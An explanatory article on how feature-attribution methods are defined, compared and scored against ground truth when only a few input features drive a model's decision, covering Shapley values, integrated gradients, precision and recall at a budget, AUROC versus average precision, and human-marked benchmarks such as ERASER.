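# How Feature-Attribution Methods Are Tested on Finding the Few Inputs That Drive a Model's Decision

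## What does it mean to say that a few inputs drove a model's decision?

A feature-attribution method explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to that output. Developers use the scores to look for faults, and auditors use them to check whether a model relies on something it should ignore. Most of these models are neural networks, whose millions or billions of internal numbers do not show why a particular input led to a particular output. Researchers have proposed dozens of attribution methods since the early 2010s. Two methods often give different results for the same output, so researchers also test the methods themselves.

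When a moderation model reads the comment "You are a stupid idiot" and answers "toxic", each of the five words is an input feature, which is any unit of the input that receives a score. Language models usually use tokens as the unit, which are words or pieces of words. The attribution score of a word is the number that a method gives it for its part in the answer, perhaps 0.5 for "stupid", 0.5 for "idiot" and 0 for the other three. Images work the same way but have many more features, such as the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 X-ray. Colouring each pixel by its attribution score produces a saliency map, a picture of the same size that is bright where the scores are high.

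### How the methods compute their scores

The first methods for deep networks used the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when one input feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the feature's value. In a weighted sum, this product is exactly what the feature adds to the total. Both scores fail where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example of a model with one input, x, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so both methods give x a score of zero even though it is the model's only input.

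Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a reference input x′ that stands for the features being absent, such as a black image. The method moves from x′ to x in a straight line, typically in 20 to 300 steps, averages the slope along the way and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has travelled:

score of feature i = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the reference. In the one-input model, the slope is 1 for half of the path from the reference of 0 to the input of 2, and 0 for the other half. The average slope is therefore ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1, which is the full difference in output.

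LIME and Shapley values need no slopes, because they work by switching features off. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, describe LIME as a local approximation. It hides random selections of words, or of image patches, and records the model's outputs. It then fits a weighted sum to those outputs, in which samples close to the original input count for more, and the weights become the attribution scores. Shapley values come from a rule of 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among the players of a game. For a model, the rule is to add the features one at a time, in every possible order, and to average the change in output at the moment when feature i arrives. If n is the number of features and v(S) the output when only the features in the set S are present, this comes to

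φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

with the sum running over every set S that leaves out i. The number of such sets doubles with each added feature. SHAP, the framework that Lundberg and Lee introduced, therefore includes ways to estimate the values from a sample of sets, and it stands in for absent features by averaging over other values they could have had.

The remaining families compute their scores from the network's internal values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys them alongside the others. Class activation maps are used with convolutional networks, an image architecture whose last layers hold a stack of coarse grids, each with high values where a particular visual pattern occurs. The method weights each grid by its contribution to the class, adds the grids and enlarges the sum to the image's size. Grad-CAM, the widely used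 version, takes the weights from gradients. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and passes it back one layer at a time, splitting each neuron's share among the neurons that fed it, so that the total stays constant. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) showed that this method reduces to gradient times input in networks with piecewise linear activations.

Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, already compute attention weights, which set how much each token draws on every other token. Using these weights as attribution scores therefore takes almost no extra computation. The problem, as Sarpong and Commey recount, is that quite different attention weights can go with nearly the same output.

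### Three senses of "drive"

None of these recipes settles what it means for an input to drive a decision. Philosophers have debated the question for decades in terms of necessity and sufficiency, and *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) connects that debate to machine learning. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) takes its definitions from the theory of actual causes. A feature is necessary for an output if changing that feature alone changes the output. It is sufficient if the output stays the same whatever values the other features take. In the weakest sense, a feature is a cause if changing it changes the output under at least one setting of the other features.

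Two versions of the moderation model illustrate the difference. Both check only for the words "stupid" and "idiot", and output 1 for "toxic" and 0 otherwise. The OR version outputs 1 if either word is present, and the AND version outputs 1 only if both are. The comment contains both words.

| | Either insult is enough (OR) | Both insults must be there (AND) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer after deleting "stupid" | toxic | not toxic |
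| Answer after deleting both | not toxic | not toxic |
| Is "stupid" necessary? | no | yes |
| Is "stupid" sufficient? | yes | no |
| Can changing "stupid" ever alter the answer? | yes, once "idiot" is gone | yes, while "idiot" is there |
| Shapley value of each insult | ½ | ½ |

Each insult's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the output across the two possible orders of adding the insults. Under OR, the first insult added raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Under AND, the first adds nothing and the second raises the output from 0 to 1. Each insult comes first in one order and second in the other, so its value is ½ under both rules. Someone who sees only the scores cannot tell whether deleting one insult would lower the output to 0.

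Other methods behave differently on the same two rules. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates the OR case with a small network whose output stops rising once its two inputs sum to 1. When both inputs are 1, the gradient is zero for each, and setting either one to 0 doesn't change the output. A gradient method and a method that deletes one input at a time would therefore both give zero to the only two inputs that matter. Deletion tests, which remove highly scored features and measure how the output changes, have the same problem.

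For AND, the result depends on the arithmetic inside the model and on the reference input. If the model multiplies its two inputs and both equal 1, integrated gradients give ½ to each from a reference of (0, 0). Sarpong and Commey point out that from a reference of (1, 0), the same method gives 0 to the first input and 1 to the second, because only the second has changed. If the model instead takes the smaller of two inputs, say 1 and 3, integrated gradients give all the credit to the smaller one, while Shapley values split it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer. That is true as long as nobody has specified what the scores should measure, so two methods can disagree without either being wrong.

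Attribution scores can also differ from causal influence on real data. Mothilal and colleagues took the top-ranked features from LIME and SHAP on three benchmark datasets about income and credit, and searched for altered inputs that would flip the model's prediction. On two of the datasets, changing features outside the top three gave more flips than changing any of the top three. It was also easy to find flips with a top-ranked feature held fixed. The comparison is a little unfair to the methods, since most features lie outside the top three and so offer more ways to change an input. Still, the top features were often neither necessary nor sufficient. *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) found a milder mismatch on data for judging oil and gas prospects, where LIME or SHAP sometimes ranked the features in a different order from their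 necessity or sufficiency.

### Minimal sufficient sets

Decisions usually rest on combinations of features, so the definitions have to cover sets as well as single features. A set is sufficient for a decision if every input that agrees with the original on that set gets the same decision. The set of all features is always sufficient, so sufficiency alone is useless as an explanation. A sufficient set is minimal if no smaller set inside it is sufficient. In the OR model, "stupid" is one minimal sufficient set and "idiot" is another. In the AND model, the only minimal sufficient set contains both words.

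One decision can have several minimal sufficient sets, which may differ in size. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) uses the rule x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃). When all three inputs are on, x₁ alone and the pair x₂ and x₃ are both minimal sufficient sets, but only x₁ is the smallest possible. Swapping AND and OR gives x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃), whose minimal sufficient sets are x₁ with x₂, and x₁ with x₃. The Shapley values are ⅔, ⅙ and ⅙ under both rules when the reference has all inputs off.

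Decisions with more than one minimal sufficient set are common outside toy formulas too. In *Procedure without Judgment*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) wrote an access policy that allows or blocks requests from AI agents based on ten features. There are 124,416 possible requests, few enough for a program to list every minimal sufficient set for each decision, and 52% of the decisions have more than one. A simple procedure finds one of these sets by starting with all the features, trying to drop each in turn, and putting it back if the rest no longer suffice. The set it finds can depend on the order in which it tries the features. On Bassan and colleagues' rule, the procedure ends with x₂ and x₃ if it tries to drop x₁ first, and with x₁ alone if it tries x₂ first.

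A test of an attribution method compares the features the method scores highest with a ground truth, the set of features that researchers believe drive the output. If the researchers list only x₁ as the ground truth, a method that selects x₂ and x₃ scores zero, even though those two inputs would have determined the output without x₁.

Researchers also can't compute all the sets for a real network. Bassan and colleagues recount earlier proofs that finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-hard even for a decision tree, and harder still for neural networks. NP-hard means that no known algorithm solves the problem efficiently in every case. Looser definitions accept a set that preserves the decision with high probability. For models with graded outputs, *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) sets a tolerance ε. A set is sufficient if keeping its features and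 averaging over the rest leaves the output within ε of the original. A set is necessary if averaging over its features brings the output within ε of the model's average output. A sufficient set can fail to be necessary when features outside it also carry evidence, as in the OR case.

Attribution scores can even rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. A feature is irrelevant here if it belongs to no minimal sufficient set. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of features from four upwards, some yes-or-no rule has an input on which an irrelevant feature gets a larger Shapley value than a relevant one. These Shapley values average over the rule's behavior on many other inputs, so a feature can get credit for its effect on those inputs. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens in trained models.

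### Why the sparse case matters

Attribution is most useful when a few features determine a model's decision and a person would not think to check them. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that learns to detect cancer from the X-rays of a general hospital and a specialised cancer centre. The centre sees far more cancer, and its images have a small timestamp in the corner. The model may learn to rely on the timestamp, which is a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. It would then do well on test images from the same two places but could fail on images from anywhere else. If the model instead ignores the timestamp and uses medical signs, a correct saliency map should not highlight the timestamp.

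Someone who tampers with a text classifier's training data can make a single trigger word switch the classifier's answer, and one sentence in a prompt of many pages can determine a language model's reply.

The base rate, meaning the share of features that are decisive, also affects what counts as a good result. If the stamp measures 60 by 20 pixels, it covers 1,200 of the image's 50,176 pixels, or 2.4%. A method that gave every pixel a score of zero would be right about the other 97.6% but would miss the entire stamp. Lundberg and Lee's tests included an early sparse case, a decision tree that used 3 of 100 features, in which LIME's scores could differ markedly from the Shapley values. This shows that the two definitions of credit differ, but not which one would lead a person to the three features.

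### Faithfulness and plausibility

A radiologist will find a saliency map convincing if it highlights a shadow on the lung, but the map is wrong about the model if the model based its prediction on the timestamp. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on distinguishing faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers often measure plausibility by how well the highlighted words match those that people marked as important. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation. The judge would have good reason to trust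 the explanation and couldn't tell that it misrepresents the model.

They conclude that a test of faithfulness should not include human judgement of the explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Nor does it show faithfulness if users perform better with the explanations. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, even though the highlights have nothing to do with its reasons.

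The rule needs a qualification for studies in which people know how the model works. Lundberg and Lee asked people to divide the credit for the output of very simple models, such as a sickness score computed from fever and cough, and found that SHAP's attributions matched their answers best. Jacovi and Goldberg list that paper among those that confuse the two qualities. But the participants knew how the models computed their outputs, so their answers were more than guesses about a black box. Still, the study measured which way of sharing credit people find natural, and it did not test SHAP on a model whose workings are unknown.

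In Arunkumar and colleagues' access policy, the right answer can be computed. A blocked request contains on average 3.55 facts that match part of a blocking rule, and so look risky, but belong to no minimal sufficient set. An explanation that cited them would sound plausible but be wrong. For most models, no such calculation is possible and nobody can observe the decision process directly, so researchers rely on indirect measures that rest on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

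## How do precision, recall and overlap score an explanation?

Once researchers know which features drove an output, they score an explanation mostly by counting how many of its top-scored features belong to the ground truth. The number of top-scored features they keep is the budget, written k. Researchers turn this count into many different scores, and when the base rate is low, two scores for the same explanation can differ by a factor of ten.

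In a hypothetical prompt of 1,000 tokens, 10 tokens determined the model's answer, so the base rate is 1%. An attribution method scores every token, a researcher keeps the 100 with the highest scores, and these include 8 of the 10 decisive tokens.

### Counting hits at a fixed budget

Let g be the number of features in the ground truth and h the number of hits, which are selected features that belong to the ground truth. Precision is the share of selected features that are hits, and recall is the share of ground-truth features that are selected, or h/g. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Overlap, also called intersection over union (IoU), is h divided by the number of features that are in the selection, the ground truth or both.

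| Score | Formula | 8 hits in the top 100 | Best possible at k = 100 | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | h / k | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Recall | h / g | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| F1 | 2h / (k + g) | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Overlap (IoU) | h / (k + g − h) | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The last column assumes one hit because 100 random tokens contain on average 100 × 10 / 1,000 = 1 decisive token. Accuracy is as uninformative here as it was for the timestamp, because the selection with 8 hits scores 90.6%, while an empty selection scores 99%.

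An explanation that selects 100 tokens and finds 8 of the 10 decisive ones has a precision of 0.08 and a recall of 0.80. The precision is low mostly because the budget (k = 100) is much larger than the number of decisive tokens (g = 10), so precision cannot exceed g / k = 0.10. Recall, in contrast, favors larger budgets. Its chance level is k / N, where N is the number of features. With N = 1,000, a recall of 0.80 is eight times chance at a budget of 100 tokens but equal to chance at a budget of 800.

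On a single input with a fixed budget, all four scores depend only on h, so they always rank methods in the same order. F1, which medical imaging papers call the Dice coefficient when it is computed on pixels, can be calculated directly from IoU, and vice versa, since F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, therefore warn that reporting both adds no information. Averages over several inputs can still rank methods differently, even when k and g never change, because IoU does not rise in proportion to the hits. With k = g = 10, a method that gets 6 hits on one input and 5 on another has a mean precision of 0.55 and a mean IoU of 0.38. A method that gets 10 hits on the first and none on the second has 0.50 for both. Mean precision and mean recall can also rank methods differently when the ground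 truths or budgets vary in size between inputs.

### Setting the budget to the size of the ground truth

If the researcher keeps exactly as many features as the ground truth contains (k = g), then precision (h / k), recall (h / g) and F1 are all equal. For example, if the top 10 tokens include 6 of the 10 decisive ones, all three scores are 0.60, and IoU is 6 / 14 = 0.43. The shared score is easy to interpret because its maximum is 1 and its chance level is the base rate.

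This score has two names. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) call it relevance rank accuracy in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* and use it on computer-generated scenes. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, plant one or two words in a text and call the score precision at k, where k is the number of planted words. More generally, k can be any number, and precision at k is the share of the top k features that are correct.

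The convenient choice of k assumes that the number of relevant inputs is known. It is known in a test, but a developer looking for an unknown fault cannot tell whether it involves one word or ten. If the developer checks the top 10 words when only 2 matter, at least 8 will be irrelevant, however good the method is. Recall at a fixed budget is closer to this situation, because the budget can be set to the number of words a person has time to read.

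Bastings and colleagues add a score that needs no budget. For each input, they record how far down the ranking the last ground-truth feature appears, and they average this depth over the inputs to get the mean rank. The best possible value is g, and a random order gives g(N + 1) / (g + 1) on average, which is 910 for the 1,000-token prompt. In one of their tests with two planted words, two variants of a gradient method had similar precision, 0.56 and 0.60, but mean ranks of 13 and 21. The variant with slightly better precision ranked one of the two words much lower on average.

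### The pointing game and the share of attribution mass

The smallest possible budget is a single feature. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced the pointing game for photographs. For each category of object in an image, the method scores a hit if the pixel with the highest attribution score lies on an object of that category, and a miss otherwise:

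pointing accuracy = hits / (hits + misses)

The pointing game does not require the map to cover the whole object, so it suits models that use only part of the object. *Grad-CAM* (2016) points out that the game measures only precision, and adds a variant in which a map also counts as a hit if the object is absent and all of the map's values are below a threshold.

Random pointing hits the target at the base rate, but it is a weak comparison. Photographers tend to put the main object in the middle, and Arras and colleagues note that always pointing to the centre of the image already does well. The scoring rules also affect the base rate. *There and Back Again* (2020) allows a margin of 15 pixels around the object. For the 60 by 20 timestamp in the corner of a 224 by 224 X-ray, that margin would enlarge the target from 1,200 to about 2,600 pixels and raise the chance of a random hit from 2.4%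 to about 5%.

All the scores so far use only the order of the features. Relevance mass accuracy, which Arras and colleagues propose alongside rank accuracy, uses the size of the attribution scores. With Rᵢ as the score of feature i and G as the ground truth, it is the share of the total that falls inside the ground truth:

mass accuracy = Σ Rᵢ over the features in G / Σ Rᵢ over all features

The formula needs scores that are zero or positive. *SVEA*, by Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and Plataniotis, calls the same quantity the energy-based pointing game. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) reports the complement, the share of attribution that falls outside the mask.

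Mass accuracy and rank accuracy can differ widely. If each of the 10 decisive tokens scores 1 and each of the other 990 scores 0.01, the ranking is perfect, but the irrelevant tokens add up to 9.9 and mass accuracy is only 0.50. If instead one decisive token scores 90, ten irrelevant tokens score 1 each and all others score 0, mass accuracy is 0.90, but the top 10 contains only one decisive token. Arras and colleagues found that mass accuracy varied more from image to image than rank accuracy, which they attribute to its sensitivity to a few extreme pixels. To limit the effect of such pixels, the 2025 paper on missingness caps the scores at the 99.9th percentile before computing anything. On a 224 by 224 image, a cap of that kind would change only about 50 pixels, so it is easy to overlook in a methods section, but it is enough to change the result.

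The chance level for both scores is the base rate, if a method spreads its attribution evenly or ranks inputs at random. *SAIL* (2026) uses both scores to check whether explanations of eye scans fall on retinal tissue. A mask of a whole tissue probably covers far more of the image than a timestamp does, which raises the chance level, so the same mass accuracy would be a weaker result for tissue.

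### Scoring the whole ranking

A researcher who doesn't want to commit to a budget can score the ranking at every cut-off at once. There are two common ways of doing this. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen decisive feature ranks above a randomly chosen irrelevant one. It is 0.5 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. Average precision goes down the ranking, notes the precision each time it reaches a decisive feature, and takes the mean:

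average precision = (1 / g) × Σ precision at rank(i), over the features i in G

It is close to the area under the precision-recall curve, which papers abbreviate as AUPRC, PR-AUC or AUC-PR.

If the method ranks 50 irrelevant tokens first and the 10 decisive tokens at 51 to 60, each decisive token outranks 940 of the 990 irrelevant ones, so AUROC is 940 / 990 = 0.95. Average precision is only about 0.10, because precision is 1/51 at the first decisive token and rises only to 10/60 at the last. Precision at 10 is zero, and a reader who checked the top 50 tokens would find none of the decisive ones despite the high AUROC.

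AUROC is so high because it compares the false positives with the number of irrelevant features. The 50 false positives are only about 5% of the 990 irrelevant tokens, though they are five times the number of decisive ones. If 9,000 more irrelevant tokens are added to the end of the ranking, AUROC rises from 0.95 to 0.995, even though the first 60 tokens are the same and average precision stays at 0.10. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (Hermary, Mejri and Aouada, 2026) describes the same effect on AUROC in searches for rare defects, which make up 0.6% of the pixels in one standard image collection and 3.3% in another.

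Researchers still use AUROC to evaluate attribution scores. *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) uses it to compare token scores with the words that experts marked, which tests plausibility. *WOMBAT* (Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues, 2026) reports both AUROC and average precision for explanations of molecules. Molecules have far fewer atoms than a prompt has tokens, so they inflate AUROC less. Even a perfect AUROC of 1 shows only that some cut-off separates decisive from irrelevant features, and a user still has to guess where that cut-off is.

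### Why average precision is not always the better choice

In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reject the general rule, often given in textbooks and papers, of using average precision whenever the features of interest are rare. They searched more than 1.5 million papers with the help of language models and found that authors often state the rule without a citation, or cite work that doesn't argue for it. They studied classifiers, but the arithmetic is the same for ranked features.

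Their argument compares how much AUROC and average precision rise when a decisive feature swaps places with an irrelevant one ranked directly above it. The swap raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, which is 1 / 9,900 in the 1,000-token prompt. It raises average precision by j / (r(r − 1)g), where r is the decisive feature's rank before the swap, j is the number of decisive features down to and including that rank, and g is the total number of decisive features, which is 10 in this prompt. Moving the first decisive token from rank 2 to rank 1 adds 0.05, while moving the tenth from rank 60 to rank 59 adds about 0.0003. Swaps nearer the top usually raise average precision more, although a large j can outweigh the effect of rank.

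Average precision therefore mostly measures the top of the list, and whether that is appropriate depends on how the reader will use the list. The table compares two flawed rankings with the same AUROC.

| Where the 10 decisive tokens rank | AUROC | Average precision | Precision at 10 | Recall at 100 | Tokens to read to find all 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10 |
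| 51 to 60 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.00 | 60 |
| 1 to 5 and 106 to 110 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 110 |
| Random order, on average | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 910 |

A developer who wants a first clue from the top 10 tokens is much better off with the split ranking, which also has the higher average precision. An auditor who has time for 100 tokens and must not miss anything is better off with the ranking that places the relevant tokens at ranks 51 to 60, even though its average precision is five times lower. McDermott and colleagues make the same distinction. They argue that mistakes near the top should count for more when false alarms do the most harm, and mistakes near the bottom when misses do, however rare the positives are. When nothing is known about the use, they see no reason to weight one mistake above another, which favors AUROC. In attribution, the use is often known at least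 roughly, and recall at the number of tokens a person can check is then more informative than average precision or AUROC.

The chance level of average precision moves with the base rate, so raw values from different datasets are not comparable. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, ran into this with synthetic signals in which the decisive stretch covered 20% of the time steps in one class and 40% in the other. A raw value of 0.4 is twice chance in the first class and no better than chance in the second. They rescale the area so that chance is 0 and a perfect ranking is 1:

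normalised area = (area − base rate) / (1 − base rate)

This gives 0.09 for the ranking with the decisive tokens at positions 51 to 60. When very few features are decisive, the expected value for a random order is slightly above the base rate (0.016 instead of 0.010 in the example), so it is safer to compute it than to assume it equals the base rate.

Luck also matters more in sparse cases. If only one feature is decisive, a random order is equally likely to give any AUROC from 0 to 1. Hermary and colleagues scored 100 random predictions at each of many ratios, and at the worst ratio, the predictions that scored above 0.5 averaged about 0.75. An AUROC of 0.75 on a single sparse input is therefore hardly any evidence that an explanation is better than random.

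### Choices that change the result

The formulas assume one score per feature, in one order. Attribution methods rarely deliver that directly, and researchers have to make several decisions first.

**Signed or absolute scores.** Many methods give negative scores to features that count against the answer. If 2 of the 10 decisive tokens count against it, a method that gets every sign right will place them at the bottom of a signed ranking. Recall then stays at 0.80 or below until the budget covers nearly the whole prompt. Ranking by absolute value brings the two tokens to the top, but mixes evidence for the answer with evidence against it. Absolute scores are the right choice when the ground truth contains everything that influenced the answer, and signed scores are right when it contains only what supported it. Bastings and colleagues, who plant words that support the label, reverse the order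 for some methods so that a positive score always means support.

**Pooling within a feature.** A language model represents each token as a list of d numbers, and gradient methods give a score to each of them. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) sets out the two usual ways of reducing these scores u₁, …, u_d to one:

mean: (1 / d) × Σ uₖ  L2 norm: √(Σ uₖ²)

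A token with the scores 3 and −3 gets 0 if we take their mean and about 4.2 if we take their norm. This choice can decide the result of a test. For BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, Bastings and colleagues found that gradients had a precision of about 0.99 in most tests with a norm but only about 0.4 with the mean, so a low score can be due to the mean rather than the gradients.

The same question arises for images, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Arras and colleagues tried ten pooling rules and reported the best one for each method and metric. Taking the largest channel worked best for rank accuracy, and squared norms worked best for mass accuracy. Each reported score is therefore the method's highest across the ten rules, and a user without a ground truth could not have chosen the rules that way.

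**Pooling across features.** When the ground truth marks words but the method scores tokens, summing the token scores favors words that the model splits into many tokens. A word with three tokens scoring 0.2 each ranks above a one-token word scoring 0.4 under the sum, but below it under the mean or the maximum. The effect of pooling can be small. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) pooled token scores over whole examples in a prompt and found the same overall trend with the sum and the maximum. The effect was larger in speech, where *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) obtained much more reliable word scores by removing whole words from the recording than by scoring short slices of sound and pooling them.

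Larger units also change the base rate. If the 1,000 tokens form 50 sentences and each of the 10 decisive tokens is in a different sentence, 10 of the 50 sentences are decisive. The chance level of precision rises from 0.01 to 0.20, although the model and the method are the same.

**Ties.** Methods that score image patches give every pixel in a patch the same value, and some methods return zeros for most of the input. Suppose a method gives a score of 1 to each of 100 tokens, including 8 of the decisive ones, and 0 to all others. Its precision at 10 can be anything from 0 to 0.8, depending on which tied tokens the software lists first. The average over all possible orders is 0.08. Average precision has the same problem. Reinke and colleagues show that two well-known image benchmarks, COCO and CityScapes, handle ties differently in their evaluation code, so identical predictions get different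 scores.

In the pointing game, ties for the highest score can favor methods that score whole patches. If the software counts a hit whenever any of the tied pixels lies on the object, such a method gets a hit even when its top patch only overlaps the object's edge. Picking one of the tied pixels at random removes this advantage, because the chance of a hit then equals the share of the patch that lies on the object.

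**Thresholds.** Overlap needs a yes-or-no selection, so someone has to choose where to cut the ranking. If the decisive tokens are at ranks 51 to 60, F1 is 0 for the top 10, 0.29 for the top 60 and 0.18 for the top 100. A researcher who picks the cut with the highest F1 has used the ground truth to choose it. The cut can also change how methods rank against each other. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) uses an extended pointing game, which Gu and colleagues had introduced because they found the original too forgiving. The extended game scores all pixels above a threshold instead of just the top one. The paper sets the threshold so that these pixels hold a given share of the total attribution. Its own method ranks first once that share reaches 67%, but Guided Grad-CAM is ahead of it at smaller shares.

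Overlap also depends on how much of the marked region the model used. A map that highlights 300 of the timestamp's 1,200 pixels and nothing else has perfect precision but an IoU of only 0.25. If the model used only one digit of the stamp, that map may be exactly right. Arras and colleagues avoid IoU for this reason.

Recall can differ greatly depending on whether it is averaged per document or pooled over all tokens. If a method finds 90 of the 100 decisive tokens in one document and neither of the 2 in another, its average recall per document is 0.45. Pooling all tokens first gives 90 / 102 = 0.88, which barely reflects the failure on the second document. Reinke and colleagues found that TorchMetrics, a popular library, pooled pixels over the whole dataset by default when computing the Dice coefficient. Pooling also causes a problem for AUROC and average precision, because attribution scores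 can be ten times larger on one input than on another, and a joint ranking would then compare numbers on different scales.

Averaging per input is therefore the safer default in sparse cases, and both Bastings and colleagues and Matuszek and colleagues do it. But with only 2 decisive features, a single miss halves the recall, so individual results vary widely and a reliable average needs many inputs. The inputs should also be independent. Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues (2022) warn in *Metrics Reloaded* against ignoring that some patients or hospitals contribute many more images than others. Prompts built from the same template pose the same problem.

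Recall is undefined when no feature is decisive, because it divides by zero, and AUROC is undefined when either none or all of the features are decisive. Matuszek and colleagues leave out molecules that consist entirely of the decisive pattern. For molecules without the pattern, they use a different test, in which an explanation passes if no atom's score is an outlier. They count a score as an outlier if it lies more than 1.5 times the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the scores) below the first quartile or above the third. A method that gives every atom the same score would always pass this test, so passing it means little without the results on molecules that contain the pattern.

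### What a report has to state

Readers cannot interpret a recall of 0.80 without knowing the number of features per input, the size of the ground truth and the budget. The first two give the base rate, and all three give the chance level and the highest recall any method could reach. If the ground truth varies in size, a paper should also report its range. It is better to report results at several budgets than at one, so that readers can look up the result for the number of features they would be willing to check. If a simple guess beats a random one, as guessing the centre of the image does in photographs, the paper should include the simple guess's score.

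Researchers should report their decisions about signs, pooling, ties and thresholds next to the result, along with whether they made them before or after seeing the ground truth and how many inputs they left out. An online catalogue of evaluation methods by DFKI, the German research centre for artificial intelligence, repeats advice to score only inputs on which the model is both correct and confident. This keeps the model's errors from counting against the explanation. But Arras and colleagues found that attribution accuracy generally rises with the model's confidence, so the filter also makes methods look better than they would be on the uncertain cases an auditor might care about. Arras and colleagues also discarded images for which Grad-CAM returned an all-zero map. An empty map is a failure for the user, and a second average that counts empty maps as failures would show how often they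 occur.

Finally, readers need to know how the researchers averaged the scores and how much the results varied between inputs and between repeated runs. For the prompt in the example, a short but usable report could be: "10 of 1,000 tokens decisive; 8 found in the top 100 by absolute score; recall 0.80, chance 0.10, maximum 1.00; one prompt, one run." Stating that there was only one prompt and one run lets readers know not to generalise from the result.

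## How can anyone know which inputs the model really used?

All of these scores need a ground truth. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish between the features responsible for the label, such as the shadow on the lung, and the features that influenced the model's prediction, such as the timestamp. Either can be called the ground truth. Attribution methods should find the features that influenced the prediction, but a radiologist can mark only those responsible for the label.

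### Marks made by people

The best-known collection of human marks for text is *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019). It brings together seven datasets in which people marked the words or sentences that support the right answer, called rationales. In one dataset, annotators marked the phrases that make a film review positive or negative. In another, they marked the passages of medical trial reports that show whether a treatment changed an outcome. The average input has 16 tokens in the dataset with the shortest texts and 4,761 in the trial reports.

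For models that select passages, DeYoung and colleagues count a selected passage as a match if its overlap (IoU) with a marked passage is above 0.5, and compute F1 from the matches. If the annotator marked ten tokens in a row, selecting six of them gives an overlap of 0.6 and counts as a match, but selecting four gives 0.4 and doesn't count, although all four are correct. The benchmark therefore also includes F1 over single tokens, and average precision for methods that score every token.

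Human marks have practical weaknesses. Annotators disagree, with the F1 between them ranging from 0.62 for questions about Wikipedia articles to 0.87 for fact-checking. Many marks are also incomplete, because annotators only had to mark enough to justify the answer. If a review praises a film in three sentences and the annotator marked one, a model that used another one loses precision. The instructions can also exclude relevant words. In one dataset, the task is to decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For "neither" pairs, annotators could mark words only in the second sentence. A model has to compare both sentences, so a correct explanation could include words from the first, which the test counts as errors.

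Better annotation would fix these problems, but a model can still reach the right answer using different inputs from those the annotator marked. One model in the ERASER tests selects tokens from a film review, then predicts the sentiment from those tokens alone. Trained without human marks, it predicted sentiment with an F1 of 0.92, but the passages it selected matched the human-marked ones with an F1 of only 0.01. Part of the gap comes from the strict matching rule, since the model may pick scattered words. The F1 over single tokens was 0.32. Training the model on human marks raised the passage F1 to 0.12 and left the sentiment F1 about the same, at 0.91.

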